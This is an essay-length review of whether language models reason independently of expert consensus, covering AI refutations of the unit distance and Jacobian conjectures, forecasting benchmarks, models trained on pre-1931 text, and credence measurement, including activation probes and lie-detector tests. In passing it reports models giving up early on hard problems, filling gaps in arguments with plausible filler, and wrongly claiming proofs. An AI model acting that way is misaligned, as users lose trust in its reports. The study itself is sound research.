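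The summary, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, considers ways to both prove and refute the conjecture. One early idea takes *d* directions of length 1 and makes a point for every combination of them. This gives *n* = 2^*d* points and about ½ *n* log₂ *n* pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid gives for large *n*, so the model drops it. Later, an example built from four basic steps refutes a guess that would have ruled out one type of construction, and the model returns to that type. An estimate for points built from *r* basic steps then suggests about *n*^(2 − 2/*r*) pairs. For *r* above 3, that would exceed a proven upper limit of about *n*^(4/3), so the model rejects the estimate.

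If the summary is faithful, earlier results influenced what the model tried next. Those results were calculations and theorems about points, distances and number systems, which a model could use without relying on how many mathematicians believed Erdős. They were also new information for the model in a practical sense. A real reasoner, unlike an ideal Bayesian one, has to work out the logical consequences of what it knows, and each one can change its credence much as an experiment would.

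### Why few people had looked there

Several contributors to the paper by Alon and colleagues tried to explain why people had missed the counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, thinks most of the human effort probably went into proving the conjecture. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, see promise in other number systems, and know enough specialised number theory to recognise that suitable systems exist.

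Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but he never considered trying to disprove the conjecture because he thought it was unlikely to be false. He imagines leading an expert to the proof with a series of short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". That hint takes one bit to state, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but he argues that it gave more than one bit of information to people who thought a counterexample unlikely. Information is usually measured as −log₂ *p*, so learning that a claim with a 5 percent probability is true provides about 4.3 bits. Understanding AI reported that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when a researcher gave it a small hint.

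A few experts did look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build one from number systems of limited size. He also considered letting the size increase, but he found the idea daunting, and such attempts often fail. Will Sawin explains that the first attempts would have been discouraging because replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives essentially the same number of pairs. That gives no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better.

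These accounts suggest that the long failure to find a counterexample was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a mathematician starts with a credence of 0.30 that a counterexample exists. If decades of searching had a 0.8 chance of finding one that existed, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.2, and the credence falls to about 0.08. If people mostly looked for proofs, and the few real searches had only a 0.1 chance of finding a counterexample, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.9, and the credence falls only to about 0.28. Experts who believed the conjecture searched less for counterexamples, and the resulting lack of them seemed to support their belief.

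Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, believes that the experts who gathered to study the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. This is hard to test now that they know the answer. Bloom describes a related effect in his later work with Sawin and others, which used similar methods on another of Erdős's conjectures. He said people try harder once they know something might be possible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

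Models might also give up too early on problems that people consider hopeless. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that the prompt behind a later OpenAI proof consisted mostly of material meant to make the model put in enough effort. Models may give up early because their training text describes such problems as very hard. If so, the consensus could affect the result by making the model search less, without appearing as a step in the argument.

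### The Jacobian conjecture

The second conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as (*x*, *y*, *z*) and return another point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or squashes space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map can be undone locally, because no two points very close to that point land in the same place. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map. Mathematicians including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner claimed proofs that contained errors, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts.

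Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted the conjecture in three dimensions on July 19, 2026, by the chronology in Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. He used the company's model Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The map has three coordinates:

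*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a tedious but routine calculation to confirm. Showing that nothing can undo the map is easier. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term vanishes and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so

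*f*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*f*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map sends three different points, including (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so nobody can tell from the result which one was the input.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that by the time he woke up the next morning, the counterexample had already passed a check in Lean, a computer program that checks every logical step of a proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in another such program, Isabelle, and extended it to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture was still open in August, according to *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

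Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao points out that the Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have a degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

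Mathematicians explained afterward why Alpöge's map works. Tao's version starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear input, so three different inputs give the same product. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, it remains clear after a small change which root belongs to which polynomial. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, and with suitable restrictions on the inputs, it becomes Alpöge's map.

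This case provides less evidence about a model's reasoning than the unit distance proof does. Neither Alpöge's prompts nor the model's output was public when the Monash Lens article appeared. Ramos and colleagues say the announcement credited Claude Fable with work leading to the map, but that does not establish how much Alpöge guided the search. It is also less clear that the result contradicted a consensus.

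### Cook's question to Claude

A couple of days after the announcement, John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Cook recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that Claude said nobody had found one and the problem was still open. It asked whether he had a source, because such a result would be major, and said that mathematicians were divided about the conjecture. In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes a similar response from an AI system he told about the counterexample.

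The most likely explanation is that Claude's training text ended before the announcement. Using a model to find a result doesn't make the result available to the model's later users. Cook also doesn't say which version he asked, and it may not have been Fable 5. His exchange is therefore weak evidence that one model held two conflicting views. Claude was also describing what mathematicians knew and believed, and Cook hadn't asked for its own credence.

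When Claude answered immediately, it had only the wording of Cook's question to weigh against training text that treated the problem as open, so it was reasonable to doubt him. Suppose the odds that a counterexample had appeared since training were 1 to 1,000, and a question like Cook's was 50 times as likely if one had appeared as if none had. The new odds would be 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent.

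If Cook had included the map in the prompt, a few lines of arithmetic would have shown that it sends two points to the same place, and a longer calculation would have given the determinant. A correct calculation settles the matter no matter how many documents call the problem open. Cook didn't report including the map, but doing so would be a simple test of independence because the training text would stay the same and only the evidence in the prompt would change.

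### From a disproof to a credence

The unit distance proof shows that a model can reach a conclusion most experts would have rejected, but not that the model disagreed with them when it started. Arul Shankar, a contributor to the paper by Alon and colleagues, noticed that a large majority of the thoughts in the edited reasoning were attempts to build a counterexample. He suggests this reflects some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. Of these, only good intuition would resemble a belief that the conjecture was false.

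Searching for a counterexample can make sense even for someone who doubts that one exists. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a conjecture is true. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving the conjecture if it is true, and a 1 in 5 chance of finding a counterexample if it is false. Trying to prove the conjecture then succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and looking for a counterexample succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The search is about 22 times as likely to succeed as the proof attempt, although the model thinks the search will probably fail.

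Following a valid proof should make a reasoner nearly certain of the conclusion, whatever it believed before. The model's final answer is a firm statement that the conjecture is false. But OpenAI prompted it for a full proof or disproof, not a probability, so a firm conclusion was part of the task. Wood points out that we can't tell from this success how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof.

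OpenAI tried many problems and announced a success. Understanding AI reports that even on the problem it solved, the model succeeded only about half the time with the largest computing budget. Suppose a model claims to disprove 50 widely believed conjectures and is right about two. At that rate, its next disagreement with experts would have a 4 percent chance of being right, but anyone who had heard only about the two successes would trust it far more than that. The failures wouldn't make either successful proof less valid, but they would matter a great deal to a user who couldn't check the next one.

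Most disputed facts can't be checked in the ways available here. An argument about the origin of COVID-19 has no equivalent to calculating that two points land at (−1/4, 0, 0). Buzzard also told Roytburg that language models tend to fill gaps in long arguments with plausible filler. A proof checker would reject a mathematical argument with such a gap, but in a historical or medical argument the filler could easily be whatever usually appears at that point in the training text. The model would then be repeating the consensus within what looked like its own reasoning.

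The best argument that the model wasn't just repeating its training text is that no source had stated the conclusion together with the construction that proves it. If the model had repeated the consensus, it would have agreed with Erdős. It might have answered "false" by chance, but it could hardly have produced several pages of valid proof by chance. Something besides what people had said about the conjecture must have determined the answer. This argument doesn't depend on what the model believed at the start, and one success is enough, however many attempts failed.

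It applies to the conclusion, but not to every step leading there. The model's answer relies on what it calls "standard facts" about number theory, and Wood found closely related ideas in earlier papers that the answer hadn't properly credited. The model presumably accepted most of those facts because they appeared as facts in its training text. Mathematicians also rely on theorems they haven't checked, which is usually safe because published theorems in a well-studied area are mostly correct.

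Premises in medicine or history can be much less reliable. Suppose a model in 1975 had learned from medical journals that all blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid and said bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. It could have written a long, logically valid argument, which no doctor had published, that antibiotics would be useless against ulcers. The conclusion would have been new but wrong, because the model took a false belief from the consensus.

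## Judging questions whose answers postdate the training text

Forecasts are easier to check than arguments about stomach ulcers were in 1975, when nobody had a quick way to discover that such an argument was wrong. If a model's training text ends in March, that text can't contain a central bank's September decision on interest rates, and in September anyone can compare the model's forecast with the decision.

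The training text may still contain predictions about the event. If most economists writing before March expected a rate cut, a model could repeat their prediction and look well informed. To find out whether a model's forecast goes beyond other people's expectations, researchers need a record of those expectations. Forecasting contests and prediction markets both provide one. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read roughly as a probability.

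### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Damani and colleagues used the same squared penalty to reward accurate confidence.

Here is an invented example with four questions:

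| Question | Outcome | Crowd | Model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | No | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | No | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | Yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.103 |

The crowd's forecasts are more accurate than the model's, but ranking the two doesn't show that their average is more accurate than either. The average improves on both because the model did better on A and C, where the crowd made its largest errors.

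### Results from the tournaments

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led this group, which also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* had given the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081.

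The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

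Metaculus, a forecasting website, has humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, a gap Metaculus couldn't distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it fell to 0.26 by summer, although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

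The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These entries are mostly systems built around several models. Cassi's, for instance, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of an ensemble, so its score doesn't measure any single model's credence. The rankings are good evidence of accuracy but little evidence of independence, because a system that reads the news can also read what other people expect.

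### With and without the market's price

Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the standard prompt for these includes the market's figure from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that figure unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50 percent gets 50, submitting the market's figure scores 70.93. About 75 percent of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher.

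ForecastBench also runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price, and they would have done even better by repeating it.

Dominus ran a stricter test on 527 entries, comparing each with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This is a harsh standard because the due-date price was ten days more recent than the one in the prompts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market when Dominus tested them alone. He thought this was fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen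 the price.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, varied both the price and access to news. Their system sends out several language-model agents to search for news, has another agent look into their disagreements, and adjusts the final figure statistically. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the market's price scored 0.096 by itself. The other results were:

| Price in the prompt | News search | Brier score |
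|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.116 |
| Yes | No | 0.103 |
| No | Yes | 0.085 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.075 |

Without news, the model did worse than the market, even when given the market's price. With news but no price, it beat the market. The researchers blocked the main prediction-market sites in that condition, but news articles may still have quoted odds or experts' predictions.

The result did not hold on a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, where the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. The researchers ran the tests after all these events had happened, so a search could return an article that revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results contained such information.

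A model that can't search is at a disadvantage against a live market, where traders keep responding to news until the question closes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) removed that disadvantage by comparing each model's forecasts with market prices from the date the model's training text ended. The human crowd still forecast better, which the paper attributes to traders pooling scattered knowledge and adjusting to one another.

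### Whether the model adds anything to the crowd

Combining the two forecasts is a better test of independence than ranking them. Let *g* be the crowd's forecast, *f* the model's and *y* the outcome. A mixture of the two is

*h* = *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*),

where *λ* = 0 gives the crowd's forecast and *λ* = 1 the model's. The value of *λ* with the lowest Brier score is

*λ* = mean of (*f* − *g*)(*y* − *g*) / mean of (*f* − *g*)²,

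and the improvement over the crowd is the square of the numerator divided by the denominator. In the four-question example, the numerator is 0.05 and the denominator 0.1125. The best weight on the model is therefore 0.44, and the improvement is 0.022.

A model can't improve the mixture if it copies the crowd, so that *f* = *g* on every question, or if its disagreements with the crowd are unrelated to the crowd's errors. But almost any model will seem to help a little if someone picks *λ* after seeing the outcomes, as in the example, so a valid test has to set *λ* using earlier questions.

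Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran this test on 4,974 questions. Most of the forecasts they tried to improve came from markets and forecasting crowds, and about a tenth came from statistical models. Four language models from the gpt-oss and Llama families received only the question, its date and the rules for settling it, without search or the crowd forecast. The researchers first corrected the existing forecasts for past overconfidence or underconfidence, so that the language models would not get credit for a correction that could be made without them.

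The best language model scored 0.0946 by itself, about 25 percent worse than the corrected forecasts at 0.0757. But adding the language models lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 1.80 to 4.90 percent). So the language models added information that the existing forecasts lacked, even though their own forecasts were less accurate.

The models helped most where few people had taken part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, their combined weight was about 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate comparison, letting a model see the existing forecast cut the value it added by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

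Other studies also found that combining a model's forecasts with market prices can beat the prices alone. Alur and colleagues found that a mixture of their system and the market beat the market on the 1,610 harder questions, although their system alone did worse than the market. Some of the benefit remains even when the model sees the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on markets about which words companies would use. Telling a model to treat the price as a starting point and update it gave a better Brier score (0.147) than merely including the price in the prompt (0.167). Mixing the updated forecasts with the price beat the price alone.

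Betting is a rougher version of the same test, since a trader profits only by being right where the market price is wrong. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made about 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio. A single portfolio could easily gain that much over one summer by luck.

Tiwari and colleagues' result also calls for caution. The models made their forecasts after the events had happened. Their official training cutoffs fell at least 31 days before each forecast date, but the training text may still have included later information. On a further 1,173 questions that the researchers had set aside, the improvement was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

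Even a solid improvement shows only that the model's forecast contains something missing from that particular crowd's, not that the model weighed the evidence itself. For example, a model that repeated the financial press could improve the forecasts of amateur traders who hadn't read it. The combination test rules out that the model is repeating the crowd in the test, but it may still be repeating opinions from its training text.

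### Borrowed methods

A model can also make a new forecast with a method it learned from its training text. Suppose someone asks whether a newly formed coalition government will fall within three months. A model that has learned that about 1 in 20 such governments do might start at 5 percent and raise the figure after reading that two ministers have quarrelled. Nobody had published a forecast for this government, but the model learned from text both the record of earlier governments and the habit of starting from a base rate, which is the frequency of similar past events.

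The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models are especially well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates. The models outperformed superforecasters first on questions generated from economic and other statistics, where those skills matter most. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI agents can now reason through a question like a skilled human forecaster. He had doubted this a year earlier, and he works with an AI forecasting company.

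A model that uses a borrowed method is still weighing evidence, and human forecasters borrow their methods too. If the model's figure rises when the ministers quarrel and falls when they make up, it is responding to events. But a model that learned its methods from experts will tend to share the faults in those methods, so it can reach its own conclusion more easily than it can escape the experts' way of reasoning. Forecasters who judged the American housing market in 2006 by its record since the Second World War would have found hardly any nationwide fall in prices. A model that relied on the same record would have repeated their mistake, even though no document had yet answered the question.

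### Models trained only on old text

Nobody can yet list the mistakes in present-day opinion, but later events and discoveries have exposed many of the mistakes in older opinion. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text written before a chosen date.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library.

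Keeping later knowledge out of such a collection is hard. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it had learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, but their model still learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalogue had given later volumes the date of the first one.

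Luo and colleagues looked for leaks more systematically by asking models about events from Wikipedia's timelines. Under a lenient standard, one version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 20.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.6 percent of those after it. The second figure may understate the leakage, since the model also failed to recall most of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as legitimate ones, about 3 percent of the later events were in its training text. The corresponding figures for talkie were 53.3 percent before its cutoff and 0.9 percent after it.

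Post-training can also bring in modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in their training examples to use only common function words and words from the historical passage it was based on.

### Surprise at later events

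Both teams measured how much later events surprised their models. They gave a model a short description of an event and calculated

surprise = −log₂ *p*(description) / length in bytes,

where a byte is about one letter of English. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several historical models, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed roughly flat across three centuries.

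This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked, but much weaker evidence about what the models would predict. A model with a 1930 cutoff would assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite television broadcast because of its vocabulary alone, whether or not the model treated such a broadcast as possible. A better test of the models' predictions would compare the probabilities of two outcomes described in nearly the same words, such as one side or the other winning an election.

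### Where the opinion of the time was wrong

Talkie's answers about the years after its training text ends sound like those of its sources. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model did not predict a second world war, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." Its answers did mention "smouldering animosities" in Europe and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. For 2026 it predicted a Europe of a billion people, covered with iron railways, and steamships that would travel between London and New York in ten days.

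By 1930, fast liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Talkie's answer of ten days seems to come from older books, since its training text includes everything the team could gather from before 1931, not just the views of that year. A few conversations can't show whether it would reject a common belief of its time, and leaked information about the war makes its answer on that subject especially hard to interpret.

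Talkie's conversation may also be a poor guide to what it learned. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie's base model did best, ahead of much larger modern models, when the researchers measured the probabilities that models gave to real historical answers. But historical models couldn't compete with commercial ones when they had to write their own answers. The benchmark measures faithfulness to the period, so a model that echoed 1930 perfectly would do very well on it.

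Testing for independence would require a claim that most experts of the time rejected but that later proved right. A good candidate is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. Most geologists still rejected it in 1930, although the matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic were well known. Researchers could test talkie by adding the fossil evidence to one prompt and more geologists who disagreed to another. The main tests by Levine and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues concern knowledge, surprise and language skills, and don't include this kind of experiment.

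### Hassabis's question about general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the far harder test of whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Much of the material Einstein needed already existed by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had begun connecting gravity with acceleration in 1907. Mathematicians had tools for describing curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted.

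Physicists in 1911 still relied on Newton's account of gravity, so a model that repeated the consensus would give Newton's answer. A model that found Einstein's equations could use them to calculate Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, and physicists could check the calculation. Success would resemble the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but it would be harder because the model would also have to find the right concepts for a new theory. The prompt would matter a great deal, because asking for a theory in which mass curves space and time would give away the central idea.

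Neither team reports having run this test. Luo and colleagues mention it as a use for historical models but warn that it would require a collection free of leaks, since one modern footnote could supply the answer. Language is another obstacle, because both collections are mainly or entirely in English and Einstein published his early work on relativity in German.

In a much easier test, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text some example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models improved slowly with size, but all their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it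 understood inverse functions.

Failures by models like these would reveal little about larger ones. The models are trained on error-prone scans of old books. In one experiment, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text. It did better on standard tests, even after they removed questions that a reader in 1930 couldn't have understood, but nobody would expect a model of its size to produce a new theory of gravity either. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the ones now finding new mathematics, so if it failed to discover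 general relativity, the failure could reflect a lack of ability more than a habit of repeating the consensus.

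## How a model's credence is measured

The experiments described so far read models' credences in several ways. Krestnikov compared the probabilities that networks gave to right and wrong solutions, forecasting tournaments scored figures that models wrote down, and Triedman and Shmatikov counted how often a model took each side of an issue. If these methods disagree about the same model, the result of an independence test could depend on which one the experimenter used. There are five main candidates:

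| Measure | What the experimenter computes |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of "yes" or "true" as the next token after a question about the claim |
| Frequency | The share of repeated answers that affirm the claim |
| Activation classifier | The output of a small program that has learned to tell true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity |
| Verbalised probability | The figure the model writes when someone asks how likely the claim is |
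| Choices among bets | The odds at which the model stops accepting a bet on the claim |

In 2024 Keeling and Street defended three claims about measuring a model's credence. The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute a credence to a model mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models, and honesty requires a distinction between the confidence a model actually has and a number that only looks well calibrated. The metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist. They might explain, for example, how a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe it, although statistical patterns in language might explain that too. The epistemic claim is that the usual methods of measuring credences may fail to track them. Later evidence bears mainly on the epistemic claim.

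### Token probabilities

Suppose an experimenter asks a model "Did the virus escape from a laboratory?" and finds these probabilities for the next token: 0.24 for "Yes", 0.06 for other affirmative words such as "Sure", 0.45 for "No" and other denials, 0.15 for words such as "Possibly", and 0.10 for everything else.

Keeling and Street consider several rules for turning such a list into a credence. Taking the probability of "Yes" alone gives 0.24, but leaves out the other ways of agreeing. Adding the probabilities of all the affirmative words gives 0.30, but the same rule gives the denial 0.45, and the credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. Dividing the affirmative total by the total for affirmatives and denials gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. That rule leaves out "Possibly", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 0.15 probability of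 "Possibly" with a 0.24 probability of "Yes". The probabilities also change when the experimenter rewords the question without changing its meaning.

A better rule would not settle what the probabilities are about. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes how often writers would continue a text in a given way (the completion distribution), how often a model that answers well would give a certain reply (the response distribution), and how likely something is in the world (the event distribution). The paper's example is the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. A model that matched a 2022 survey of American adults might tell about 10 percent of users, perhaps with complete confidence, that the Earth is flat. Its answers would represent public opinion fairly well, but a model that gave the best answer it could would never say "flat".

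Completion probabilities can also be wrong about undisputed facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

A base model's completion probabilities tend to follow how often its training data asserts each answer. A test for echoing that uses these probabilities to measure credence is therefore biased toward finding an echo, even if the same network could weigh the evidence when prompted differently. The share of people who hold an opinion isn't the probability that it is true, even when their opinions are good evidence. If 60 of 100 independent judges say yes, and each is right 60 percent of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000.

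An assistant's response probabilities can mislead too. Like the model that predicts a biased coin, an assistant that puts a laboratory accident at 30 percent should never name it as the likelier origin. Wagner and Abend therefore reject the common argument that a mismatch between a model's wording and its token probabilities shows that it conveys uncertainty badly. They conclude that having the model write out the probability is the sound method, unless developers train a separate estimator. Their argument concerns what each number measures, so it doesn't establish that the written figures are accurate.

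### Repeated answers

Counting answers over many runs avoids reading token probabilities, but the counts depend on the experimenter's settings. The temperature *T* divides the network's raw scores before the software converts them to probabilities. With two possible answers, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. A model that says "yes" 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would say it 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and 60 percent at 2. Another setting discards unlikely tokens before the software picks one, and a strict enough cutoff would leave only "yes".

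Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded is the least arbitrary choice, because it matches the conditions of training. But at this setting, the frequencies of one-token answers approach the token probabilities, and they found no positive reason to think that these frequencies would equal the model's credence.

When a model reasons at length before answering, the frequency of its answers can mislead in the same way as response probabilities. A model that concludes in every run that a claim is 60 percent likely will answer yes every time, and the experimenter will record a credence of 1.

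Asking a model the same question several times helps show whether its position is stable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as a stance that its assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and dropped the questions on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted truth. Excluding those questions makes sense in a study of lying about known facts, but it removes the cases in which a model might have departed from consensus.

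### Classifiers trained on activations

Experimenters can also look inside the network with classifiers like the probes that Slocum and colleagues used. As the network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The experimenter records the list *h* for many statements already labelled true or false, and then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

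comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. This is the simplest kind of classifier, and some versions use a small neural network instead.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this type of method on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained classifiers on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tried them on other statements and on simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers.

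| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, with none in the training set | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, with negations on the other subject in the training set | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Most of the classifiers trained without negated statements did worse on them than guessing, which would score about 50 percent. Whatever these classifiers had learned to detect matched truth in plain statements but not in statements containing "not".

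Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a classifier on the model's activations to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, with one of them close to 0. The classifiers met both conditions but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In two of the three layers, they had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation. The method also can't measure degrees of confidence, because part of its penalty is the square of the smaller probability. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 add 0.0001 to the penalty, while 0.60 and 0.40 add 0.16, even if the model's real credence is 0.60.

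Later work has largely explained the failure on negations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements about cities failed on negated ones, but one trained on both kinds also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the strongest pattern depends on the layer. In early layers, a pattern that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10 percent for a pattern that holds for both affirmative and negated sentences. By the middle layers, the general pattern was stronger. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that such consistent patterns appear only in capable models.

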